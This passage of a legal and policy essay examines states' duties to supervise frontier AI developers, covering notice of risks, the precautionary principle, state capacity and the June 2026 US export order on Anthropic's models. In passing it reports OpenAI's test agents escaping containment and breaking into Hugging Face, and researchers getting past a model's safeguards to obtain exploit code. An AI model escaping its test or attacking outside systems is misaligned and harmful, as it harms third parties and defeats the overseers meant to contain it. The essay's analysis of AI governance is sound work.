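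A state's own decisions can also show what it knew, as Albania's watch on the channel did. The US government's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models is another example. If someone later misused one of the models, the order would make it hard for the government to claim that it had no reason to think them dangerous, but it would not prove that officials knew of the particular danger that materialised.

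### Warnings to legislators and the Security Council

Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that, on a straightforward extrapolation, AI systems might be able to enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026. Since a legislature is an organ of the state, the United States cannot claim that the testimony was private. The forecast did not prove that AI systems already had this ability, but it gave Congress a type of harm to check for and a date by which to check.

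British ministers would find it very hard to claim that nobody told them about OpenAI's security incident, because they replied to the Joint Committee report that cited it.

The Security Council has discussed AI since 2023. At its first meeting on the subject, China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. At a further debate in September 2025, speakers warned of risks ranging from cyberattacks to autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

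On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Amodei, Bengio, and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei warned of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and of the loss of control over advanced models, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The United States, China and the United Kingdom are permanent members, so the main home states were present.

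States' replies to the warnings are perhaps better evidence of what they know than the warnings themselves. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said governments could not rely on technology companies to keep people safe, while China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. Neither government could easily claim later that it had seen no need for rules. Kratsios, for the United States, repeated his opposition to a global regulator but urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions.

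Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Delangue told the Council that AI had attacked his company, referring to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. From that day at the latest, every Council member had notice that one company's controls had failed. His statement cannot show what the United States knew before the attack, but it could be strong evidence of what it knew if a similar failure happened at OpenAI afterwards.

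All these speakers had interests of their own. Delangue, for example, used the attack to argue for open-source AI, which his company hosts. A government may discount a warning for such reasons, but it should still verify what it can, because a company's account of its own tests or accidents is often the earliest evidence available.

Official warnings can also be too broad to establish much about what a state knows. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Governments heard this warning, but experts disagree about such extreme risks, so hearing it does not amount to knowing that it is true. India's ambassador said in the November debate that the risks of AI "are real", as reported in ETV Bharat's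 *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). He was mainly talking about armed conflict and misuse by terrorists, so his statement is little evidence of what India knows about a developer's internal controls.

| Evidence | States with the clearest notice | What they had notice of |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Countries that nominated advisers | General risks, including help with biological weapons |
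| UN Panel's report, July 2026 | All UN member states | General risks |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifications, 2025 | United States | Possible dangerous abilities of named models |
| UK AI Security Institute's findings | United Kingdom | Weak safeguards in every system tested |
| US tests of DeepSeek | United States; China through publication | Weaknesses of named models |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September 2026 | The 15 Council members | General risks and one company's failure of control |

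### States that do not look

One objection is that this standard rewards ignorance. Corfu Channel gives the objection some support, because Albania's careful watch over the channel was among the best evidence against Albania, and a state with no lookouts might have won. Similarly, the United Kingdom funds an institute that discovers dangerous abilities, and the government then has to act on them, while a country without such an institute can say that it never knew. Ministers might therefore conclude that Cruz was right to close her testing office.

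Due diligence is usually understood to include a duty to investigate. In its commentary on the 2001 prevention articles, the International Law Commission said that a state must make reasonable efforts to inform itself. It must also keep taking appropriate measures to identify dangerous activities, including those whose dangers it does not yet appreciate. The ICJ, in its climate opinion, similarly expects states to actively seek out scientific information. Albania's failure to investigate was one of the facts that counted against it.

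A court applying this duty to frontier AI could first ask whether the state had enough general warning to start an inquiry. The main home states have had that warning since 2025 at the latest. The court would then ask what a reasonable government with that state's resources would have examined and found. The state would have constructive knowledge of those findings. If Cruz's office would have confirmed the virus instructions within a month, her state would be in much the same position as Alba's from then on.

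If the tests would not have revealed the danger, the state has no constructive knowledge of it, as the complaint about police records in Osman suggests. But the state may still have broken a separate duty to assess the risk, if one exists.

The reply does not fully remove the advantage a state gains from ignorance. The Commission's articles do not cover every kind of harm, and a poor state cannot be expected to test every model its residents use. It is also difficult to prove what a test would have shown. Methods for testing AI change quickly, the developer may be the only one with access to the model, and it may have withdrawn the model before a court hears the case. Laws that require reports and allow inspections would make this proof easier.

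But investigating also helps a state defend itself in court. In Osman, the United Kingdom won on the right-to-life claim because it could show what the police had known at each stage and why their judgments were reasonable. A government with dated test results and a record of its decisions can defend itself the same way. Without them, it has to persuade the court that there was nothing to find. That is especially awkward for the United States after Kratsios told the Security Council that governments should develop expertise of their own.

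## Acting on a risk that is uncertain

A government may know that many experts fear human extinction from AI, but it has no past cases from which to estimate the odds. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate anyway. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. International courts accept a modest version of this principle, mainly for the environment. This version supports a duty to investigate the risk and take sensible precautions, but probably not a duty to stop companies from building AI until they prove it safe.

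### An argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody can put a reliable figure on the probability, but it is not zero.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so a state may not use uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring such a grave threat.
3. The right to life protects people from grave but uncertain threats, and not only from certain or imminent ones.
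4. States therefore have a legal duty to regulate the development of AI, including by private companies.

The first step rests on two technical problems. People may be unable to control a system more intelligent than they are, and the system may pursue goals that its developers did not intend. If people kept control, they could correct a system with bad goals, and a system with good goals might be safe even without their control. The danger is greatest when people lose control of a system with bad goals. Druzin and colleagues think that waiting for proof could be fatal, because governments may get no second chance after losing control of a very capable system, whereas they can correct a failed climate policy.

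The third step gives complainants somewhere to bring a case. Few international courts would have jurisdiction over a claim based on precaution alone, but several courts and committees hear complaints about the right to life.

### How uncertain the risk is

A non-zero probability of disaster is a very low threshold for requiring a state to act. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, opponents warned that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered convincingly that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. No state had a duty to stop the collider merely because somebody could imagine a disaster.

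Courts require more than that. In its climate opinion, the ICJ held that the probability and severity of harm together determine whether an activity carries a risk of significant harm. Extinction is the most severe harm, so a low probability might be enough, but there must be some evidence. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) looked for "plausible indications of potential risks", and the ICJ has since agreed.

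AI meets this test more easily than the collider did. Nobody has as good a reason to dismiss the danger from AI as there was to dismiss the danger from the collider, and many of the people who build AI systems take the danger seriously. But scientists dispute whether the threat exists at all, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. That makes the case weaker than one in which scientists accept a danger and disagree only about its likelihood.

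Druzin and colleagues cite survey evidence from 2022. In one survey, more than a third of researchers on language technology agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues write that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher, but that figure seems to describe different people, surveyed by the research group AI Impacts.

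When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023, the median answer was about 5%. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a good record of prediction, put it at about 0.4%.

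The first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, found that some experts considered a loss of human control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but grave enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition still reported wide disagreement. Bengio gave the Security Council a stark warning in September, but many of his colleagues would not say the same about extinction.

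This spread of opinion probably matters more to a court than any average, because it shows that the fear is not a fringe view. But the evidence on extinction is nowhere near strong enough for the stringent standard the ICJ applied to climate change.

### Binding rule or guide

Governments adopted the most influential version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off "cost-effective measures" merely because the science is incomplete. The declaration is not binding, but treaties on climate, biodiversity and other subjects contain similar language.

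Lawyers disagree about whether the principle binds states outside those treaties. ITLOS saw a "trend" in 2011 towards making it customary law. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2010), written in Pulp Mills, counts it among the general principles of international environmental law. However, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel in a dispute over genetically modified products noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. Druzin and colleagues cite this finding in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because their second step depends on the principle's legal status.

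The ICJ's climate opinion left open whether precaution is customary law. The Court called precaution an "approach or principle", without choosing between the terms, and used it as a guide for interpreting other rules. By contrast, it held that the duty to cooperate in protecting the environment is customary law, and that the "polluter pays" principle was not part of the law it had to apply.

The Court also agreed with ITLOS that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the Court as stating unequivocally that precaution applies where the science is uncertain. She is right, but the Court was interpreting the duty to prevent environmental harm, and it said that precaution guides states "where applicable".

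Precaution therefore seems to make an existing duty stricter without creating a new one. Anyone relying on it against a home state must first show that the state has a duty to prevent the harm, perhaps under the no-harm rule or the right to life. So the argument for regulating AI could succeed even if precaution is not a general principle of all international law, as long as it is part of the care that an existing duty requires.

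### Permission or obligation

On the weak reading, precaution allows a state to regulate before it has proof but does not require it to, so a citizen cannot use it against a government that does nothing. It does help a government defend its regulation against a trade complaint. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. A country that blocked a foreign AI model because of warnings like Bengio's could make a similar argument. It would still have to comply with the trade treaty, because the Appellate Body held in 1998 that precaution does not by itself override the treaty's ordinary meaning.

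On the strong reading, a state must act even without proof. The best human rights example is Tătar v. Romania (2009), which followed a cyanide spill at a gold mine. The European Court of Human Rights drew on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life. Romania had not seriously assessed the dangers of the plant or informed the public about them.

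In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, the European Union's Court of Justice went further, holding that EU lawmakers had to act as soon as they became aware of serious scientific information about the potential health risks of a fairly new product. But the EU's treaties require a high level of health protection, so the case is weak authority for what the United States or China must do.

Even the cases that impose a duty mostly require modest steps. In the MOX Plant case (2001), Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the United Kingdom from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal declined, but held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. Applied to AI, these precedents support duties to assess a danger, inform the public and share information with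 other governments, but they offer little support for a ban.

### Who has to prove what

The most demanding reading of the precautionary principle would make a company prove that its product is safe. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, describes shifting the burden of proof as one interpretation of a principle whose precise meaning is still uncertain.

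In Pulp Mills, Argentina argued that its river treaty with Uruguay took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. It also argued that the treaty placed the burden of proof equally on both countries. The ICJ (2010) rejected both arguments. It held that a party that asserts a fact has to prove it, and that although precaution may help to interpret a treaty, it does not reverse the burden of proof (para. 164).

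The Court softened this rule slightly by expecting the respondent to provide any evidence it held that could help resolve the dispute. A home state that held a developer's test results would therefore be expected to share those that were relevant. But this would help the claimant little if the state had never obtained the results.

Pulp Mills concerned the burden of proof in a case between two states. It does not prevent a legislature from placing that burden on companies, as many countries do when they require a manufacturer to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Druzin and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, although they concede that a general reversal of the burden lacks sufficient international support.

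Their best argument comes from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent in a case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it, as AI developers do. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic also provides a precedent. It required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would not be hazardous.

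However, Druzin and colleagues also say that governments should not authorise AI products until the potential adverse effects are "fully understood". Nobody fully understands a large AI model, so this would in effect ban them all, including those that pose little danger. Medicines regulators, by contrast, approve a drug on the evidence of trials, sometimes without knowing exactly how it works. A more practical rule for AI would require evidence about specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Even this rule would depend on better tests, since evaluations cannot yet establish that a system is safe.

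### From the environment to human life

Nearly all these precedents concern pollution, health or food, but Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has always been about people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". Governments later applied precaution to toxic chemicals, genetically modified organisms and food safety. The EU's General Court extended it to health and consumer safety, although the EU treaty mentioned it only in connection with the environment.

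Arie Trouwborst, an environmental lawyer, read the history more narrowly, concluding in 2007 that the precautionary principle in general international law covers only the environment. Many of the later extensions are in treaties, and a state that accepts precaution for modified crops has not accepted it for software by doing so. The wider reading is possible but needs more evidence that states feel bound by precaution in new fields.

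The comparison with climate change is strong in one respect, because waiting for conclusive proof of either danger would mean acting too late. Small island states made this argument about climate change in 1991, when the science was less certain than it is now. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," said Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN. But by then scientists had measured rising carbon dioxide for decades and understood how it traps heat. Scientists today have no comparable measurements connecting current AI models to human extinction.

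The right to life is a better basis for the argument because it covers threats of every kind and may require a state to regulate a dangerous activity before anyone dies. Yuval Shany, the lead author of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, said that states have to deal with the causes of a threat and cannot wait until "the very last minute". But the comment covers "reasonably foreseeable" threats, and it endorses precaution only in its passage on the environment.

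Druzin and colleagues also cite Daniel Billy v. Australia (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a danger from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The case shows that a threat need not be imminent for the Committee to examine it. The islanders who brought the complaint won on other rights, but their right-to-life claim failed, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government could make the same defence about AI, though it would have to show that it was using the time.

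If a court accepted the first three steps, it would still have to decide what the state should have done. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave the form of regulation open and invite others to work on it. They describe only the core of the duty, which is to keep assessing the risks and to maintain the kind of deterrent framework required in Öneryıldız. A state with no rules for frontier developers and nobody studying the risk would struggle to defend itself. Weak rules would be easier to defend, because courts usually let governments choose their means.

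### Certain benefits and uncertain harm

John McGinnis, a US law professor, wrote in 2022 that there was an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at that stage. He argued that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while experts do not agree that it threatens human existence, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of ITIF, a Washington think tank, had warned in 2019 that precautionary policies would limit innovation and economic growth, and thought that existing laws or more nuanced ones could deal with the real problems. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that a California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction".

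These critics are right that caution can do harm. If a rule delays an AI system that would have helped to find a cure, patients may die. International law also considers benefits, and in Pulp Mills the ICJ looked for a balance between economic development and environmental protection. But the benefits of AI as a whole are not a measure of how much would be lost under a particular rule. For example, three weeks of safety tests would not prevent a new medicine from being developed. McGinnis's advice to wait also assumes that regulators will learn enough before the harm occurs.

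In reply, Druzin and colleagues distinguish cost-benefit analysis, which determines whether a measure's benefits exceed its costs, from cost-effectiveness analysis, which identifies the cheapest way to reach a given goal. They argue that the Rio Declaration's phrase "cost-effective measures" does not require a state to show that the expected benefits exceed the costs.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. A government fears an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. It could require outside testing for $2 billion a year or station inspectors in every laboratory for $6 billion a year. Either measure would halve the yearly probability of the catastrophe, but nobody knows what that probability is.

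| Yearly probability | Expected yearly saving | Do the benefits of testing exceed its cost? | Do the benefits of inspectors exceed their cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 billion | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100 | $50 billion | Yes | Yes |

Under cost-benefit analysis, the government should do nothing if the probability is 1 in 10,000, since testing is worthwhile only above 1 in 2,500. But if the government has already decided to halve the risk, testing is the more cost-effective choice whatever the probability, because it achieves the same reduction for a third of the price.

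Cost-effectiveness analysis cannot show whether halving the risk was a sensible goal. Somebody has to decide that first, and a government that chose its goals without considering cost could spend heavily on a remote danger. Cost-benefit analysis does weigh the goal against its cost, but an official who puts a high enough value on the survival of humanity can use it to justify almost any measure against extinction, however small its probability.

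The legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes a compromise in which cost-benefit analysis of AI rules would give more weight to the worst outcomes. If the government in the example counted the catastrophe at five times its cost, the expected saving at 1 in 10,000 would rise to $2.5 billion and testing would pass. The multiplier is arbitrary, but at least the government would have to state it openly. Kolt also doubts that the market will deal with these risks, because developers compete to build more capable systems and do not bear the full cost of harm to society.

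Critics of precaution often cite *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which Cass Sunstein argued that a strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing, since both regulation and inaction carry risks. However, Sunstein accepted an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, favouring a large margin of safety by the least costly means. Druzin and colleagues use this exception effectively against McGinnis, who relies on the book.

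Sunstein's exception does not settle which rules to adopt, because regulation could also contribute to a catastrophe. If strict limits in careful countries left careless countries with the most capable models, the overall danger might grow. That risk is a good reason to start with testing and security, which do not require a country to stop its own developers while others continue.

### What the incidents of 2026 change

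In its climate opinion, the ICJ says states have to take appropriate measures to prevent significant harm where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of it. If the science is uncertain, it says they should not refrain from or delay preventive action.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. One part of the risk from AI, that agents will escape a test and attack outsiders, is therefore no longer speculative. A government can justify rules on containing agents by the ordinary case for preventing harm, without relying on the precautionary principle. McGinnis's advice to wait is also much weaker for this risk, because regulators have a real failure to study.

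Extinction is still an uncertain risk. The break-in did not show that people would be unable to stop a more capable system, or that such a system would kill anyone. But the UN Panel warned that key risk factors for a loss of control had come together that year, and a state that ignored the incident would find it harder to argue that it had no plausible indication of a larger danger. A sceptic could reply that engineers make most technologies safer by learning from small failures, which is true as long as the failures stay small.

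Containment, outside testing and incident reporting would help against another break-in as well as a loss of control, so a state can justify them whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction. Precaution matters most for measures that make sense only if the extreme risk is real, such as a limit on how capable a model may become. On the evidence available in 2026, a state may adopt such a limit but is not clearly obliged to.

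## What a state is able to do

A state's capacity to prevent harm by a frontier AI developer consists of legal authority, practical influence, expertise and money. Legal authority is the power to give the developer orders. Practical influence comes from whatever the developer would lose by refusing, such as customers, servers or its employees' right to work in the country. The state needs expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous and whether a safeguard works, and money to pay for experts and enforcement.

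A state is least likely to be excused for lacking a power that it could have given itself. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, Britain argued that its own law had not given officials enough power to stop the warship built for the Confederacy. The tribunal held that a state cannot excuse a lack of due diligence by pointing to weaknesses in its laws. A developer's home state probably could not excuse itself by arguing that its regulators had no legal power to inspect the developer.

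### The influence test

In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide. The first factor in judging its efforts is its "capacity to influence effectively" the people likely to commit the genocide (para. 430). That capacity depends on the state's distance from the events, its political and other links with those people, and what international law allows it to do.

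Serbia had closer political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces than any other party to the Genocide Convention did, although the forces were not its organs. Serbia said it had been powerless to stop the massacre, but the Court did not believe this. The Court added that it was enough that Serbia had the means to try and manifestly did not use them, even without proof that it definitely could have prevented the genocide (para. 438).

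Distance limits a state's influence over a software developer less than its influence over an army. The links that matter for an AI developer are its place of incorporation, staff, government contracts and computing power. A state with many of these links has more influence, and therefore has to do more, than one whose residents only use the developer's chatbot.

The Court also held that a state cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. One reason is that several states together might have succeeded where one could not. Suppose a developer would ignore an objection from any one of three governments with large markets, but would delay a dangerous release if all three objected. Each government could truthfully say that its objection alone would have changed nothing. If that were a defence, all three could stay silent without breaching their duty.

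The Court required only measures that "might have contributed" to prevention, so a state does not have to take useless ones. It refused to order compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the genocide. A country harmed by a foreign AI system might similarly win a declaration that the home state broke the law, but not compensation.

The Court has also considered a state's means in cases outside the Genocide Convention. In 1980 it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran from militants, partly because the authorities had the means to protect it. In Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo (2005), Uganda complained that Zaire had tolerated rebels near the border between the two countries. The Court did not treat Zaire's inaction as tolerance, noting that neither government had been able to stop the rebels in that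 remote, mountainous area.

### Rich and poor states

One way international law deals with inequality between states is to give all of them the duty but require more of richer ones. The Rio Declaration refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the ICJ applied the same idea to due diligence in its climate opinion. However, the Court said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. The effort required grows as a country develops.

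The second answer is equal treatment. It comes from a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a state to sponsor it. The request for the opinion began with Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, which wanted to sponsor a company but feared it could not afford the liability if something went wrong.

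The Chamber held that the sponsor's duties in general apply equally to rich and poor states. It warned that otherwise companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in poor ones in the hope of lighter rules, making those countries sponsoring states "of convenience". It allowed some differences in how states apply precaution, because the relevant rule refers to their capabilities. It also said developing countries should receive help with training.

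The two answers seem to fit different situations. It is reasonable to ask less of a poor country that only uses foreign AI, because it did not choose to host the dangerous activity. A country that invites a frontier developer to train models there did choose to, and if it cannot supervise the developer, it can decline the business or ask for help first. Expecting this of poorer countries could make it harder for them to enter the industry, which is a serious drawback, but a lower standard for them would attract the developers that most need supervision.

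The Chamber also said that a state cannot meet its duty merely by signing a contract with the company, and that it needs laws, regulations and administrative measures. If a court followed this reasoning for AI, a home state that relied only on a developer's written promises would be in a weak position.

### Disproportionate burdens and the minimum

Human rights courts limit how much a state must spend on preventing harm. In Osman, the European Court of Human Rights said that the duty to protect life must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, because policing is difficult and governments have to choose priorities. A health ministry could therefore justify funding vaccines before chatbot testing, provided it had considered the risk from chatbots.

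The limit does not excuse a state that ignores a cheap precaution. In Öneryıldız, Turkey objected to the cost of dealing with the slums around the rubbish tip. The court answered that installing a gas-extraction system in time could have been effective without taking an excessive share of the state's resources.

The International Law Commission set a minimum in its commentary on the 2001 prevention articles. A state's economic level affects what due diligence demands but does not release it from the duty. Every government should have some infrastructure and exercise a basic level of vigilance over hazardous activities on its territory. For AI, this would probably include:

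- an official who is responsible for the subject and whom other governments can reach;
- a legal power to stop a dangerous operation in the country;
- a way to warn hospitals, banks and other likely victims;
- a procedure for dealing with credible reports from abroad.

None of this requires the ability to test a frontier model. Beyond this minimum, what a state owes depends on its position, as a comparison of three kinds of state shows.

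| | Developer's home state | Large market state | Small state hosting a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Over the company, its staff and its work before release | Over sale and use in its market | Over the building, its operator and its power supply |
| Practical influence | Strong and immediate | Depends on how much revenue the market provides | Can cut off computing power, but the developer may move elsewhere |
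| Expertise | Can hire or consult people close to the developers | May have its own institute but depends on access to models | Usually very little |
| Money | Large budget | Large budget | Small budget, perhaps with income from the data centre |

### The home state and the order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners working on cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

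The Commerce Department's export control order of 12 June applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

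On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company described to Fortune (2026) as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Four days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

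The order is very good evidence that a home state can influence its developers. The United States took one of the world's leading models out of use on the day it gave the order, and it obtained a change in the safeguards before lifting the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to some future models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government tests. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that OpenAI similarly accepted a government-supervised rollout of its GPT-5.6 model. The United States therefore could not plausibly argue that it was powerless over its developers.

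The order is weaker evidence that the state had suitable legal authority. Export control law covers who receives a product, but the worry was about what anyone could do with the model. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, an analysis by AI Frontiers, calls it plausible that the government wanted to block the model for Americans too and used export controls because they were available. Ten days before the export control order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a system to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary.

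According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process, but that this order did not meet that standard. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, was glad that the controls had ended but told CyberScoop that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Congress could fix this by passing a statute.

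The government may also have lacked expertise. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported that each could produce the same demonstration of the exploit as Fable 5. If so, the order stopped a model for something weaker models could also do. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but the government published no technical case to check it against.

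### What a large market can demand

European governments had no say in the June order, even though their companies also lost access to the models. Momtaz, Csernatoni and Hurel discussed what this meant for Europe's strategic autonomy in the Carnegie podcast *Why Is the United States Restricting Access to Frontier AI?* (2026). Countries where developers sell their models still have some influence, because developers need customers.

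PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for market states to use this influence together. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would make access to their combined markets conditional on tests before deployment and independent audits. They would also pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and report incidents to one another. LaForge and Orr want them to prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and note that more than 30 political leaders have already endorsed a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency.

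The proposal addresses a weakness of acting alone. Just Security observed that when Indonesia banned Grok, a chatbot that was producing sexualised deepfakes, the ban could not compel action anywhere else. British regulators demanded answers from the company but had no authority abroad, so users in some countries could still make the images. A developer that lost several large markets at once would have a much stronger reason to change the product for everyone.

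A coalition would have to overcome some difficulties:

- A developer might withhold its newest model. In 2024 Meta said that it would not release a forthcoming model in the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there. Governments whose hospitals and factories depended on AI might give way first.
- Each member would be tempted to leave the coalition and offer easier terms in return for early access or investment.
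- The United States might retaliate against a rule that mainly affected US companies. The Economist warned in a leader that Washington could one day exploit its allies' dependence on AI, as it has exploited their military dependence.
- A test before sale comes after training, and does nothing about a model that the developer uses only internally.

The fourth difficulty matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, not through a product on sale. A coalition could respond by setting conditions for the company as well as the model. It might refuse access to any developer that does not let independent auditors inspect how it contains agents under test. This would intrude deeply on another country's industry and be harder to negotiate.

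The EU can already act without a coalition, because the AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Economist suggests that a country can also gain influence by buying a lot of AI, which gives developers a reason to lobby against export restrictions, or by using a choke point in the supply chain, as the Netherlands could with ASML's chipmaking machines. The magazine was mainly discussing access to AI, but a country could use the same advantages to bargain for safety.

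British lawmakers could also write a statute that reaches foreign developers only where necessary. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommended that a UK law cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. The government would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. This would suit a state with good evaluators but little control over US companies, provided the developer's home state has a regulator whose assurances it can trust.

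### A small state with a data centre

Suppose a country of two million people hosts a large data centre that a US developer rents. Its government has no AI evaluators and cannot tell from the electricity meter whether the machines are running a model for customers or training a dangerous one. But it has authority over the building, and an order to cut the power would take effect quickly.

The government should use the control it has. It could require a data center's operator to know who rents the computers, keep an engineer on call and have a tested procedure for shutting down part of the site. If a foreign government reported an attack by AI agents running on those computers, officials could verify the report and order the operator to isolate the machines without needing to understand the model.

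It would be unreasonable to expect the country to assess every training run in advance. But if it had attracted the developer by promising not to ask questions, the Seabed Chamber's warning about states of convenience would apply. The best time to ask for more is before construction. The Economist describes possible deals in which developers promise a country the same models Americans get in return for data centres. The country could ask for safety audits and a share of the monitoring costs in the same negotiation.

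### Borrowing expertise

Even rich states have small teams for examining frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, although some of them promote AI rather than supervise it. In 2024, Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute that later became the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

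These figures come from different years and are only roughly comparable, but they are clearly much smaller than the industry's. According to The Economist, OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, which is 10,000 times the US figure. A regulator needs less money than the companies it supervises, since testing a model costs far less than building one. It also does not have to rely on taxes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and a rich home state could pay for AI inspectors the same way.

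Some writers would instead let private bodies do much of the technical work. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a "regulatory market", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a non-state group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
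2. It licenses several private regulators, which design their own tests and requirements for reaching that outcome.
3. Each developer must hire one of them and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the private regulators' performance and suspends or withdraws the licence of one that fails.

Hadfield thinks competition would attract investment in better tests, which governments cannot develop fast enough. She compares the scheme to FINRA, a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. The Economist reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also proposed a hybrid regulator modelled on FINRA. But FINRA has no competitors, so its example does not show whether the competition in Hadfield's scheme would work.

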